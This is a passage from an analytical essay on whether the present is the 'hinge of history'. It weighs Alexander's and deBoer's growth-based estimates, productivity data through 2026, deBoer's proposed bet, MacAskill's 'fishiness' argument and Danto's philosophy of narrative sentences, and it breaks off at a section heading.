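Alexander first measures progress in inventions by world output. In real terms, this rose from about $40 trillion a year when deBoer was born to about $120 trillion in 2024, so two-thirds of all the growth in history happened in deBoer's lifetime.

Alexander thinks this overstates recent progress. Suppose the Agricultural Revolution raised a harvest from 10 bushels to 100, and a new tractor raises one from 10,000 to 10,100. The tractor adds more bushels, but it increases the harvest by only 1%, while the Agricultural Revolution multiplied it by ten. He prefers a logarithmic measure, which counts every doubling of the economy as the same amount of progress. He estimates that, on this measure, about 20% of all progress has happened since deBoer was born.

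The answer depends on where the counting starts:

share of progress = ln(120 ÷ 40) ÷ ln(120 ÷ starting output in trillions)

To get Alexander's 20%, world output must start at about $0.5 trillion. If it starts at $0.1 trillion, the share is about 15%. Suppose that people before the modern era each produced roughly $1,000 worth of goods a year. About 500 million people were alive in 1650, so output would have reached $0.5 trillion around then. Starting at that level would leave out nearly all the growth between the invention of farming and the seventeenth century. If the calculation starts instead in 8000 BC, with five million people, initial output is $5 billion and the share drops to 11%.

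MacAskill points out another problem with these sums. Economies are very hard to compare over such long periods because people at different times can buy different things. Someone who loved dodo meat above all else, for example, would think that some people in the past were much richer than we are.

Output also grows when more people work. Alexander therefore tries total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. After eyeballing a chart in an economics paper, he estimates that deBoer's lifetime contains 35% of the absolute growth in productivity and 15% of the logarithmic growth. The two figures are consistent if productivity has risen about fourteenfold in all and by almost half since deBoer was born. Alexander settles on 15% as the prior probability that the most exciting technological advance in history so far happens in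 deBoer's lifetime. He warns that he has ignored complications, such as the difference between a whole life and a life so far, that could change his results by a factor of two or three.

Alexander then estimates the chance of a singularity, which he defines, following the economist Robin Hanson, as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. There have been two such changes. He reasons that if each had a 15% chance of falling within a stretch of progress as long as deBoer's life, the chance of another in our lifetimes is about 30%.

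The 30% figure is the expected number of revolutions (0.3), which is slightly higher than the chance of at least one. Two coin tosses produce one head on average, but the chance of at least one head is 75%, because sometimes both land heads. If revolutions arrive at random at Alexander's rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. If the count starts at the dawn of farming, which gives a share of 11%, the chance is about 20%. These corrections are small compared with the gap between either figure and deBoer's 1 in 3,000.

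A more important assumption is that the next lifetime will contain as much progress as the last one. On the output measure, the world economy would have to triple again, to $360 trillion. If it grows only half as much in logarithmic terms, to about $208 trillion, the chance of a revolution falls to about 14%. Alexander checks his result by noting that the Industrial Revolution happened only three or four lifetimes ago. But the Agricultural Revolution came thousands of years before that, so the check supports a figure near 30% only if one already accepts that progress is the right thing to count.

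### DeBoer's case that change has slowed

DeBoer directly challenges this assumption in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. He argues that even if Alexander's productivity figures are right, technological growth has been dramatically slower over the last 50 years than over the 100 years before, so it may slow further. He relies on *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, in which the economist Robert Gordon compares the American economy from 1870 to 1970 with the decades since, sector by sector.

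DeBoer then asks the reader to imagine two time travellers, one going from 1910 to 1960 and the other from 1960 to 2010. These are his figures for what each would find in the United States:

| | 1910 | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor plumbing and electricity | Rare | Nearly universal | Nearly universal |
| Keeping food cold | Delivered ice | Refrigerator in most homes | Refrigerator in most homes |
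| Households with a car | Horse and cart for most people | Over 80% | 90% |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | Nearly all |
| Babies who die in their first year | About 15% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Life expectancy, men | 45 to 50 | Over 65 | 76 |
| Life expectancy, women | 50 to 55 | 73 | 81 |

The traveller from 1910 finds every part of daily life transformed, while the one from 1960 finds better versions of familiar things. DeBoer makes the same point by comparing two fifteen-year intervals: from Sputnik to Apollo 17, the last crewed Moon landing, and from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14.

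DeBoer's list favours the earlier period because measures that were close to 100% by 1960, such as the share of homes with electricity, could hardly improve afterwards. He mentions these ceiling effects, but they matter more than he allows. Infant mortality fell by about 12 percentage points in the first half-century and by only 2 in the second, but the proportional declines were much closer, at nearly sixfold and then more than fourfold. The comparison also covers only the United States. Most families in China and India got electricity and refrigerators after 1960.

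Even with these allowances, the table makes it hard to conclude that American life changed more from 1960 to 2010 than in the 50 years before. If importance means scale of change, the middle of the twentieth century has a better claim than the present, at least in the richest countries. One of deBoer's readers drew this conclusion while arguing against him. If progress follows an S-shaped curve that was steepest in the mid-twentieth century and has been flattening since, the reader thought, people centuries from now would still take a great interest in the steepest part.

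The slowdown weakens Alexander's estimate less. He bases his 15% on deBoer's own lifetime, which falls almost entirely within the slow decades, so the figure already includes the slowdown so far, and only a further slowdown would lower the odds. His argument requires one more lifetime about as productive as the last. It doesn't require exponential growth to continue forever, which is the view deBoer spends most of his reply attacking.

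DeBoer also objects that, by Alexander's reasoning, people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. But people in the 1810s would have been right, since the Industrial Revolution was under way. People in the 1910s would also have been right in a sense, since they might have lived to see most of the changes in deBoer's table. The objection works only against the claim that our time is more important than theirs. Alexander's 30% doesn't support that claim, because it is the chance of a change as large as two that have already happened.

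### Productivity figures up to 2026

American productivity growth has picked up only modestly since the two men argued. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour worked outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the same release.

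Output per hour rises whenever firms buy more equipment for their workers, and American firms have been spending heavily on artificial intelligence and data centres. Total factor productivity, which allows for that spending, has grown much less. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a statistical model that divides the past into periods of high and low growth. The model gave a 57% probability that the United States was in a high-growth period at the end of 2025 based on output per hour, but only 21% based on total factor productivity. The more recent figures in the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) are weaker still. Total factor productivity grew by 1.1% over the year to mid-2026, but fell by 0.42% after an adjustment for how intensively firms were using their workers and machines.

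None of this rules out a boom that is just beginning. When the economists reran their model with data only up to 1997, in the middle of the computer and internet boom, the signals were similarly mixed.

Even a boom like that one would be tiny compared with what Hanson's definition requires. Between 8000 BC and 1 CE the world's population grew by about 0.05% a year, and if incomes hardly changed, output grew at about the same rate. Output now grows at about 3.5% a year, 70 times as fast. If a singularity means another speed-up of that size, the world economy would more than triple every year. By that standard, productivity growth of 2.2% instead of 1.5% is only a partial recovery from a slow decade.

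In 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would stay basically normal until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying that he chose economic measures because they are more or less objective, whereas "the Singularity" is vague enough for people to keep changing the criteria. zeshen, a user of the forum LessWrong who would take deBoer's side on nearly every point, lists some of the terms. DeBoer loses if, for example, real output rises by more than 35% over the three years or productivity grows by more than 8% in any one of them. At present growth rates, deBoer would easily win on both counts.

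But he could win the bet without showing that Alexander's prior was too high. An expected 0.3 revolutions over about 40 years implies roughly a 2% chance in any three-year period. Such a short bet is therefore a weak test of a 30% chance spread over a lifetime, though it does test the forecasts of people who expect a transformation within a few years because of what they see AI doing now.

### Rapid growth and a single planet

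MacAskill, though sceptical, accepts two arguments that the present is highly unusual. One is that humanity still lives on a single planet. If people eventually settle other star systems, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many worlds. People alive before then may have more influence because one disaster could kill everybody, any given sum of money is a larger share of the total, and almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else immediately. A message to the nearest star takes four years, and one across the galaxy takes 100,000.

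He thinks this should raise the probability of the hinge claim a good deal, but he doubts that the danger from living on one planet is as large as Parfit supposed. The risk of a major asteroid collision is about 1 in 100 million a year. Astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide, and people would probably survive an impact anyway. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at about one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of it to superintelligent AI with goals that conflict with ours, and a second planet would be little protection against that.

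Living on one planet does not distinguish this century from most others either, since every human so far has lived on Earth. Instant worldwide communication is recent, but it could last for a very long time. MacAskill thinks that people may remain mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and may then stay within the solar system for much longer. Light crosses the asteroid belt in about an hour, so even then one group could fairly easily influence all the others.

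The other argument, which MacAskill considers the strongest for the hinge claim, is that economic growth this fast cannot last. In a calculation he takes from Hanson, growth of only 2% a year for 10,000 years would make the world economy about 10^86 times its present size, or 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Rapid growth must therefore be a brief exception in any long history. The present period may also be important, because if the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to come across those technologies when they are inventing things quickly.

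The same point weakens Alexander's estimate if we consider all of history, including the future. If output eventually grows to a trillion times its present level, which would take about 1,400 years at 2% a year, deBoer's lifetime would contain about 3% of all logarithmic growth, down from 20%. The greatest invention would probably still be to come, although 3% is far higher than the odds we get by counting trillions of trillions of people.

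MacAskill suggests that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance that it falls within our own 10,000 years. If nothing else distinguishes the 100 centuries in that period, each gets a 0.1% chance, which is the bottom of the range MacAskill gave for the present century in his 2019 post. Raising that to 50% would require evidence about a thousand times more likely to appear if this century is the most influential than if it isn't. MacAskill adds that rapid growth may even reduce the leverage of people who care about the distant future, because long-term plans are hard to carry out while technology keeps changing unpredictably.

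Dividing the 10% equally is a simplification, since growth won't stay this fast for all 100 centuries. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the most advanced economies is already slowing, and demographic projections under which growth falls further, or turns negative, by the end of this century. If fast growth lasts only from 1800 to 2100, three centuries share the 10% and each gets more than 3%. That makes the prior for the twenty-first century much higher, but the twentieth century gets the same prior, and should probably get a higher one, given deBoer's evidence about the pace of change.

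## Whether the belief comes from self-importance

DeBoer thinks the hinge claim is improbable, and he has an explanation for why people believe it. In his first essay, he told Harari, Alexander and the others on his list to ask themselves how much of their view of the future comes from "a deep-seated need to believe that their times are important". He suggested that they feel this need because they think they are important, or want to be.

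This charge is independent of his counting argument, because people's self-importance and the odds of 1 in 3,000 don't affect each other. A person's vanity or modesty also doesn't show whether they live at a turning point.

In his reply to Alexander, deBoer said he was not criticising anyone's intellect or character. In his view, we all tend to overrate our place in the world because we each experience it with ourselves at the centre. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), he named a second cause, widespread dissatisfaction with modern life. People who are tired of commuting, loan payments and pointless meetings, and who fear illness and death, want something to sweep it all away. DeBoer called these two causes the "twin pillars" of the excitement about AI, and admitted that he too has to remind himself that he doesn't live in a privileged time.

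That admission weakens the first part of his explanation. A bias that everybody shares can't explain why Alexander takes the prospect of a transformation seriously and deBoer doesn't. Dissatisfaction would have to explain the difference, and deBoer's evidence that it does is mainly some believers' angry replies to their critics.

The charge also fits some versions of the hinge claim better than others. The claim about leverage, that you are among the most influential people who will ever live, is much more flattering than the thought that an engineered virus may kill your children. DeBoer tends to treat predictions of doom and of paradise as the same wish to escape ordinary life. But if hopes and fears both count as wishes, it is hard to see how anyone could make a dramatic forecast without inviting the charge.

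### Why MacAskill calls the claim "fishy"

MacAskill has a stricter version of the suspicion, which doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives. He says the hinge claim is "fishy" as well as unlikely, and uses a pack of cards to explain the difference.

If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the order you see had a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68. You still have no reason to doubt it, because some order had to come up. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, you should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack, even though this order was just as improbable. A result is fishy when another explanation would make it likely and is not itself wildly improbable. MacAskill draws on the philosopher Paul Horwich, who called such results "surprising".

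Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dealer opened a new pack and forgot to shuffle it, and that new packs always come in perfect order. To compare the two explanations, multiply the probability of each by the probability of the result if it is true:

Not shuffled: 1/1,000 × 1

Shuffled: 999/1,000 × 1/10^68

The first product is about 10^65 times as large as the second, so the dealer almost certainly forgot to shuffle. Forgetting would not explain a jumbled order, because a new pack doesn't come in one.

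MacAskill applies the same comparison to someone who has concluded that they live at the hinge of history:

P(I reason poorly) × P(this seems to be the hinge, if I reason poorly) ≫ P(I reason correctly) × P(this seems to be the hinge, if I reason correctly)

≫ means "much greater than". Hardly anybody lives at the hinge, so the right-hand side is tiny because people who reason correctly will hardly ever conclude that they do. People who reason poorly may conclude this quite often.

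MacAskill doesn't put numbers into the formula, so the percentages below are invented. Suppose that people who reason poorly have a 50% chance of concluding that they live at the hinge, while people who reason correctly conclude it only when it is true. Take a prior of 1 in 100 million, MacAskill's figure for a future of a hundred trillion people. If there is a 20% chance that you reason poorly, the left-hand side is 10% and the right-hand side is 0.8 in 100 million. If you then conclude that you live at the hinge, the odds are 12.5 million to one that you reasoned poorly.

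The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for two higher priors. The prior of 1 in 100,000 is the chance of being among the million most influential people of the next 1,000 years, and 1 in 50 is the chance of living in the one crucial 20-year period of those 1,000 years. Each entry is the chance that you are reasoning correctly, given that you seem to live at the hinge.

| Prior | 20% chance of reasoning poorly | 2% chance | 0.2% chance |
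|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 12.5 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 50 | 14% | 66% | 95% |

With the lowest prior, you could trust your conclusion only if you reasoned poorly less than once in 50 million times, and nobody is that reliable. With a prior of 1 in 50, an error rate below about 4% is enough. The argument from fishiness is therefore strong mainly because the prior is low. Someone who prefers a prior like Ord's can agree with MacAskill about human bias and still trust a careful argument that the present is decisive.

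The error rate also limits how much an argument should change anyone's belief. The strength of evidence is its Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If a line of reasoning leads people to the hinge claim 10% of the time when the claim is false, then the fact that it has persuaded you has a Bayes factor of at most 10, however convincing it feels. MacAskill calculated that raising a prior of 1 in 100 million to a posterior of 1 in 10 would take a factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. He saw no reason to give the arguments for a time of perils or a value lock-in millions of times the weight of a good trial. They are informal and mostly concern future events, and he thought that few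 outside critics had examined them in depth.

This limit applies to evidence that consists of somebody's judgement, but not in the same way to facts that other people can check, such as the speed of economic growth or humanity's confinement to one planet. A person's reasons for wanting to believe these things don't affect whether they are true.

### Salience, advocacy and Li Si

MacAskill thinks we are likely to reason poorly about the hinge claim, partly because the present is more salient to us than other times. We can see what is happening around us, whereas the important events of the future will involve technologies and institutions that nobody has heard of yet. To a lesser extent, we also underrate the past, because we take its results for granted and find its societies unfamiliar.

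People may overrate whatever they know best, which for most of them is the present but for some is another period. The history student Armus, in *An Embarrassing Confession* (2026), admits to ranking seventeenth-century Britain among the most important places and periods in history, and suspects that this comes from studying its philosophy.

MacAskill's other reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to gather arguments for a conclusion one has already reached. He includes himself and Parfit, who both wanted the world to do much more to prevent human extinction, even if its probability is low. It would suit them if people who don't share their concern for the distant future believed the risk was high, whether or not it was, and MacAskill thinks this could lead him and Parfit to overstate the danger without realising it. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* (2026), DeBoer makes a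 cruder accusation of the same kind against the heads of AI companies, whose wealth, he says, depends on people believing them.

MacAskill's historical example is Li Si, a philosopher and adviser in the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states immediately, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He warned that if the ruler waited, the other lords would recover and form an alliance, and then nobody could unite their lands, not even someone with the virtues of the Yellow Emperor, a legendary sage king.

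MacAskill offers this as a case of salience bias, but Li Si was right that his time was very important. Qin completed its conquests in 221 BC and founded the first Chinese empire, and emperors ruled China, with interruptions, until 1912. Li Si was wrong to think that the chance would never come again, because the Qin dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after the conquest and the Han dynasty reunited the country within a few years. He also had a motive for calling his time unique, since telling a king that delay would be fatal is a good way to make him act.

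### Earlier people who expected a turning point

Much of deBoer's evidence for the bias is historical. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, he argues that people in every age have expected an event that would divide history into a before and an after. His examples include Pai Mārire, a Māori movement that looked to the archangel Gabriel to rid New Zealand of European influence, and the Jacobins of the French Revolution, who expected a republic governed by virtue and reason. He also recalls a Xhosa girl in southern Africa who persuaded her people that killing their cattle would bring a rebirth and drive out the British. They killed the cattle in 1856 and 1857, and a famine followed. DeBoer says people who predict upheaval today claim to be smarter than everyone who was wrong before, which is also what the earlier believers thought.

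All these people were wrong about what would happen, but they may still have been right that their time was important. British settlers and soldiers were taking land from both the Māori and the Xhosa, and the struggles of those decades shaped the lives of both peoples for generations. The French Revolution did not produce a republic of virtue, but the 1790s were still an important decade in France. DeBoer's examples are good evidence that people foresee deliverance when none is coming, but weaker evidence that they imagine turning points in quiet times.

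His technological examples are closer to the present case. He says that when scientists were sequencing the human genome, clever people expected the results to transform medicine and perhaps end death, but that the consequences were famously disappointing. In his 2026 essay, deBoer adds that people have said for seventy years that nuclear fusion is twenty years away, that personal computers were supposed to bring the paperless office, and that every home was supposed to have a large 3D printer by now. He thinks each generation of technologists uses imagination to fill the gap between what its tools can do and what it wishes they could do, "and calls it the future".

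DeBoer doesn't say who made most of these forecasts or when, and he chose them because they failed. A fair test would take a large number of forecasts, including successful ones, and count how many came true. It would also have to include people who expected little to change. Without that count, his list shows that false alarms happen but not how often, so it can't provide the error rate required for MacAskill's formula.

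DeBoer's 2026 essay also weakens his earlier objection about people in the 1810s, 1860s and 1910s. He writes that a civilisation-scale technological transformation has happened once, between roughly 1870 and 1970, and that nothing before or since comes close. By this account, someone in 1910 who believed they were living through the greatest technological change in history was right, even though they were presumably no less self-centred than people today and would have faced the same accusation.

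### The bias towards normality

Some of deBoer's readers questioned the skeptics' motives in turn. One, commenting on his first essay, wondered whether deBoer himself had an urge to believe that the present is just another unremarkable stretch of history. Another, responding to his reply to Alexander, suggested that people find it comforting to expect the future to resemble the present because they would rather not think about the wonders they will miss after they die.

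Guesses about motive can point either way. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used to think that forecasters' dates for human-level AI were too early because they wanted to live to see it, but later decided that the bias had run in the opposite direction. The commenter had repeatedly found that adjusting for people's supposed motives, instead of looking at their statements and track records, was easy to justify but "actively misleading".

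There is better evidence for a bias towards normality than these guesses. Armus quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes on the Londoner of 1913, who could order goods from all over the world by telephone while drinking his morning tea. He regarded his way of life as "normal, certain, and permanent, except in the direction of further improvement". A year later Europe was at war. People underestimate improvements too. About 10% of American babies died in infancy in 1916, and Armus thinks parents then would have struggled to imagine that medicine and sanitation would prevent about 95% of those deaths within a century.

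Armus's change of mind doesn't fit deBoer's explanation very well. In 2022 Armus expected to live through a fairly ordinary period and thought the twenty-first century would matter less than the twentieth. By 2026 progress in AI had led Armus to expect greater risks and rewards in the next century than in any earlier period. Someone who only needed to feel important would have had no reason to wait until after 2022 to believe this. But one person's account proves little, and MacAskill could reply that the news about AI made the present more salient.

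The charge of self-importance would also have applied to people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War. They too saw the world from their own position, and many had political reasons to stress the danger, but the weapons existed. One of deBoer's readers made this point by comparing him to a passenger who quotes the low accident rate of airliners after a wing has come off, where the loss of the wing stands for the invention of nuclear weapons. The charge counts less against people who judge the period from outside. Somebody born in 2000 who ranks the Cold War above their own time is not flattering themselves, though they could still be mistaken.

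### Whether anyone at the hinge could recognise it

Armus also objects that MacAskill's reasoning would never allow people at a real hinge to recognise it. This is very nearly true with MacAskill's lower priors. Suppose a hundred trillion people will live and a million of them are at the hinge. If a tenth of the others wrongly believe they are too, there will be 10 trillion mistaken believers and at most a million correct ones. Telling all of them to distrust their reasoning would be wrong for only about one believer in 10 million, but those are the people whose decisions matter most.

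Armus answers that we should act differently when we have unusually strong evidence of an existential risk or a value lock-in, even if the evidence is not statistically compelling. Armus says it would have been silly to visit Los Alamos in 1945 and insist that the physicists building the atomic bomb should not behave as if they were at a hinge of history.

That seems right, but the physicists could have justified great care without any view about history as a whole. They only needed to think that the bomb might be extremely dangerous and that their choices might affect how people used it. MacAskill's argument is consistent with this, and he favours much stronger action against extinction even if its probability is low. He doubts the stronger claim that no later generation will have better opportunities.

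### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

By the time he wrote *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer thought Alexander was growing impatient with disagreement. He was responding to Alexander's post about screening embryos for inherited diseases, which he praised as thorough and suitably sceptical. Near the end of the post, Alexander had asked whether people would still be growing old and injecting insulin for diabetes in 2070. DeBoer thought the contrast between the careful analysis and this passing remark showed that the fear of death had led Alexander to relax his usual standards.

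DeBoer granted in the same essay that AI might eventually change the world as much as people predict, but he asked those making the predictions to show him the changes instead of promising them. He pointed out that cars had visibly remade the United States within 25 years of going on mass sale, and that anyone on a hilltop at night could see whether the town below had electricity. This is a reasonable test of how much the world has changed. It works less well for danger, because in 1950 the same town would have looked much the same from the hilltop whether or not a bomber could reach it.

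DeBoer tried to settle part of the argument in February 2026 by offering to bet $5,000 on a normal economy, according to a quotation on Astral Codex Ten. He mentioned Alexander's interest in prediction markets, whose supporters believe that people forecast better when they have something to lose. A bet also tests sincerity, since people who hold a belief mainly for comfort may hesitate to risk money on it.

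The full terms appear in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a prediction market on the offer. DeBoer has to be right about all 17 conditions. Among other things, unemployment must not exceed 18%, the S&P 500 share index must not fall by more than 60% or rise by more than 225%, and no official category of occupations may lose half its jobs. In late February 2026 the traders gave him a 61% chance of winning. Several commenters thought this was much too low, because the economy could suffer a historic upheaval without breaching most of the limits. Others pointed to the condition on occupations. If the official categories are narrow enough, job losses in a few small occupations could breach it even in an otherwise normal economy.

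According to an unconfirmed summary in TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander objected to these terms and proposed a ten-year bet instead. Turning down the three-year bet would not show that he was insincere. His lifetime estimate implies only about a 7% chance of an economic revolution even in ten years, so he should expect to lose either bet. People who fear extinction have a stronger reason to decline, since they could not collect if they were right.

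## Whether a possible future event can be evidence about the present

Defenders of the hinge claim mostly point to things that have not happened, such as the building of a superintelligent machine, the settlement of another star or human extinction from an engineered plague. A critic can object that such events are not evidence about the present, because an event that may never occur leaves no traces to examine today, and citing it assumes what the defender was supposed to prove. A junior clerk might say that she is the most important person in her company because she will one day run it. Her colleagues doubt that she will, so the promotion she expects can't convince them. Someone who calls 2026 the hinge of history because of what AI will do in 2060 seems to be in the same position. DeBoer comes close to this objection when he asks people who predict a transformation to show him changes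 instead of promising them.

The objection combines two questions: whether a later event can make an earlier time important, and whether anyone can know this beforehand. If the clerk ends up running the company, her biographer will be right to treat the year she joined as important in the company's history, even though her colleagues may have had no way of knowing that at the time.

### Danto on narrative sentences

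The American philosopher Arthur Danto discussed both questions in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He thought historians depend on "narrative sentences", which describe one event by referring to a later one. An example is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." Nobody could have known this when rebels in Prague threw the emperor's officials out of a window that year, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last.

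To show that better information would not have helped, Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it all down. The Chronicler could describe the 1618 fall from the window perfectly, but could not record that a thirty-year war had begun. Isaac Newton's birth would be recorded like any other. Danto concluded that living after the events they study does not put historians at a disadvantage, since they could not write history otherwise.

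Adrian Haddock points out in *Danto's Dialectic* (2008) that the Chronicle is less limited than it first appears. By 1648 it contains both the start and the end of the war, and a reader can connect the two. Only the newest entries have no later ones to connect them to, and the present is always among these, which makes its importance hard to judge.

The hinge claim has the form that Danto described. "People in 2026 lived at the hinge of history" describes 2026 by referring to whatever comes afterwards. *Knowledge and Narrative* (van den Akker, 2025) uses the term "narrative thesis" for a statement that redescribes events as a whole with a beginning, a middle and an end. The hinge claim is a narrative thesis, but nobody has yet seen the end of the story it refers to.

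So a later event can make an earlier time important, but only some later events can. According to an article in First Things, the philosopher David Weberman sets two conditions. A chain of causes and effects must connect the two events, and the later event must be relevant to the earlier one. The birth of the French writer Denis Diderot meets the causal condition for his book *Rameau's Nephew*, since he could not have written it without being born.

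The causal condition alone rules out some versions of the hinge claim about AI. Suppose a machine built in 2090 settles humanity's future, and its design would have been the same whatever people had done in the 2020s. The 2020s would then be close to the hinge but not part of it. If the machine's builders rely on safety methods that researchers worked out in the 2020s, the decade has a real claim to importance. The relevance condition is also necessary, because without it every remote cause of the machine, such as the birth of a builder's great-grandmother, would qualify.

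Danto's own idea of significance doesn't fit the hinge claim well. On Haddock's reading, an event has historical significance only through its connection with later events that interest later historians, so its significance can fade when their interests change. On that account, human extinction could never be historically significant, because no historian would be left to be interested in it, yet Parfit would have called it the most significant event in history. For the hinge claim, significance has to mean an event's effect on the future, whether or not anybody studies it.

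Some kinds of importance don't depend on the later event. A driver who goes through a red light at full speed is in danger even if the road turns out to be empty. Danger is a probability and leverage is an expected value, so a period can be high in both even if the disaster never comes. The objection is strongest against claims of retrospective significance, the importance an event has only because of what followed from it. A critic of claims about danger or leverage has to show that the probability was low, and the fact that nothing has happened yet is not enough to show that.

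### Whether anyone can know before the sequel

Danto also warned against claiming to know the significance of events before seeing what comes after them. He was criticizing what he called substantive philosophy of history, the attempt to describe the whole course of history, including the part still to come. Immanuel Kant, for instance, hoped that somebody would find laws in human history as Kepler and Newton had found them in the movements of the planets. *Interpretation & History* quotes Danto's contrast between historians, who describe past events by referring to later ones that have also happened by the time they write, and philosophers of history, who refer to events in their own future. Danto thought that this could not produce knowledge because "we are temporally provincial with regard to the future", a the passage quoted in the preprint *What did Danto show?*. Someone who believes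 in a time of perils or a coming value lock-in is doing philosophy of history in Danto's sense.

Haddock replies that knowing about later events is different from living after them. A narrative sentence requires knowledge of the later event, but Danto needs an extra argument to show that only people who live after the event can have that knowledge. Some people clearly have it beforehand. An astronomer in 2026 can describe that year as the last one before the total solar eclipse of August 2027, and know that the description is correct.

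Danto offered two such arguments. One is that statements about the future are not yet true, and nobody can know something that isn't true. Haddock answers that this depends on a disputed view of tense. Somebody who said in December 1980 that Argentina would invade the Falkland Islands can be understood as making the timeless claim that Argentina invades at some time after that date. Argentina invaded in 1982, so the claim was true. Even if Danto is right about truth, forecasts would not be worthless, since a bookmaker can set sensible odds on a race without deciding whether it is already true that a particular horse will win.

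Danto also argues that people can falsify predictions about themselves. If you predict that I will resign on Friday, I can resign on Thursday. Haddock thinks that a revised version of this argument succeeds, but only for events that people could easily bring about or prevent. He doubts that these make up a large part of the future. He recommends examining claims to foreknowledge one at a time and asking what basis each could have.

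Danto's argument leaves part of the hinge claim intact, whether or not people could falsify the forecast that AI will destroy humanity. If they could easily falsify it, by building AI safely or by not building it, then nobody can know that the forecast is true, but people have the kind of influence that believers in the hinge attribute to them. If they could not falsify it, Danto's argument doesn't apply, and the present may be dangerous without being influential.

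According to *What did Danto show?*, the difficulty also arises in biology. When a group of animals becomes separated from the rest of its population, nobody can tell whether a new species has begun to form until many generations have passed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described biologists as "retrospectively crowning" such an event. But biologists can still judge earlier how likely a new species is. It is more likely if the group is on a remote island that no other members of the species can reach than if the group is across a shallow river.

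The same preprint distinguishes this uncertainty from another cause of ignorance, the lack of a concept. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching the rocks of a Welsh valley for fossils, but didn't notice the scratched rocks and stranded boulders that glaciers had left all around them. Astronomers likewise took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole. In both cases, the facts were already settled and visible, but observers did not know what they were seeing. Similarly, the most important feature of 2026 may be one that nobody can yet describe.

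This is a reason to distrust detailed stories about the future more than general ones. The philosopher Louis Mink, whom the preprint also discusses, observed that we may be able to predict that a famine will cause migration, but not how many people will leave, when, or where they will go. Similarly, someone might have good reason to think that a new technology will settle humanity's future but little reason to trust any particular account of how.

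### The evidence is in the present

Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a dam above a town, and the mayor has to decide this week whether to evacuate. The crack and the decision matter because there may be a flood. The evidence for that possibility is the crack itself, which anyone can inspect now, and the fact that dams with cracks fail more often than dams without them. A resident who objects that the flood hasn't happened has misunderstood the engineer.

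Arguments about the hinge of history can work in the same way. Suppose that present facts, such as the speed of technical progress, justify a 10% chance of a great technological transition this century. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the transition, if it comes, settles the long-run future. If nothing else could make the century decisive, then:

Pr(this century is decisive) = Pr(transition) × Pr(it settles the future, if it happens) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

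This calculation treats the transition as a possibility, not a fact. Evidence affects the result through the two probabilities, and it can change one without changing the other. Suppose researchers discover something that is three times as likely if a transition is coming as if it isn't. The odds of a transition would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25%, and the chance that the century is decisive would rise to 12.5%. A discovery about whether powerful machines would keep their values for thousands of years would change the 50% instead.

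A transition this century would give people now alive decisive influence only if they could affect how it goes. If there is only a 20% chance that they could, the chance that they hold decisive influence is 20% of 5%, or 1%. If the century ends without a transition, that won't show that 5% was too high, because events with a 5% chance usually don't happen.

Sceptics also reason from events that haven't happened, some much more than others. DeBoer's 300,000 years include 50,000 that are still to come, but leaving them out only changes his odds from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 2,500. MacAskill's much longer odds depend almost entirely on a trillion trillion people who may never exist. If possible future events couldn't be evidence about the present, his argument would be much weaker.

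MacAskill has another argument of this kind, which relies on induction from the past and doesn't require a low prior. He asks whether we would want a well-educated European in 1600 to spend money on doing good or to pass it on to us. Such a person probably believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice. They knew nothing of the risk from asteroids or supervolcanoes, and could have done nothing about either. They also accepted slavery and thought that people of other races and religions mattered less. MacAskill thinks we would clearly prefer that they pass the money on, and that we would prefer this, less clearly, of people in 1920 and 1970 too. Since growing knowledge has made each generation better at doing good, and knowledge will probably keep growing, he expects later people to have more influence than we do.

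This is a reasonable argument, and it has the same structure as the one about the dam. Facts that MacAskill can check make a future event likely, and that event would affect how important the present is. He could be wrong if extinction or a lock-in comes before those wiser people are born, a risk he acknowledges but accounts for separately. A critic who accepts his argument can't reject the case that we live at the hinge of history merely because it also concerns the future.

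### Where the reasoning becomes circular

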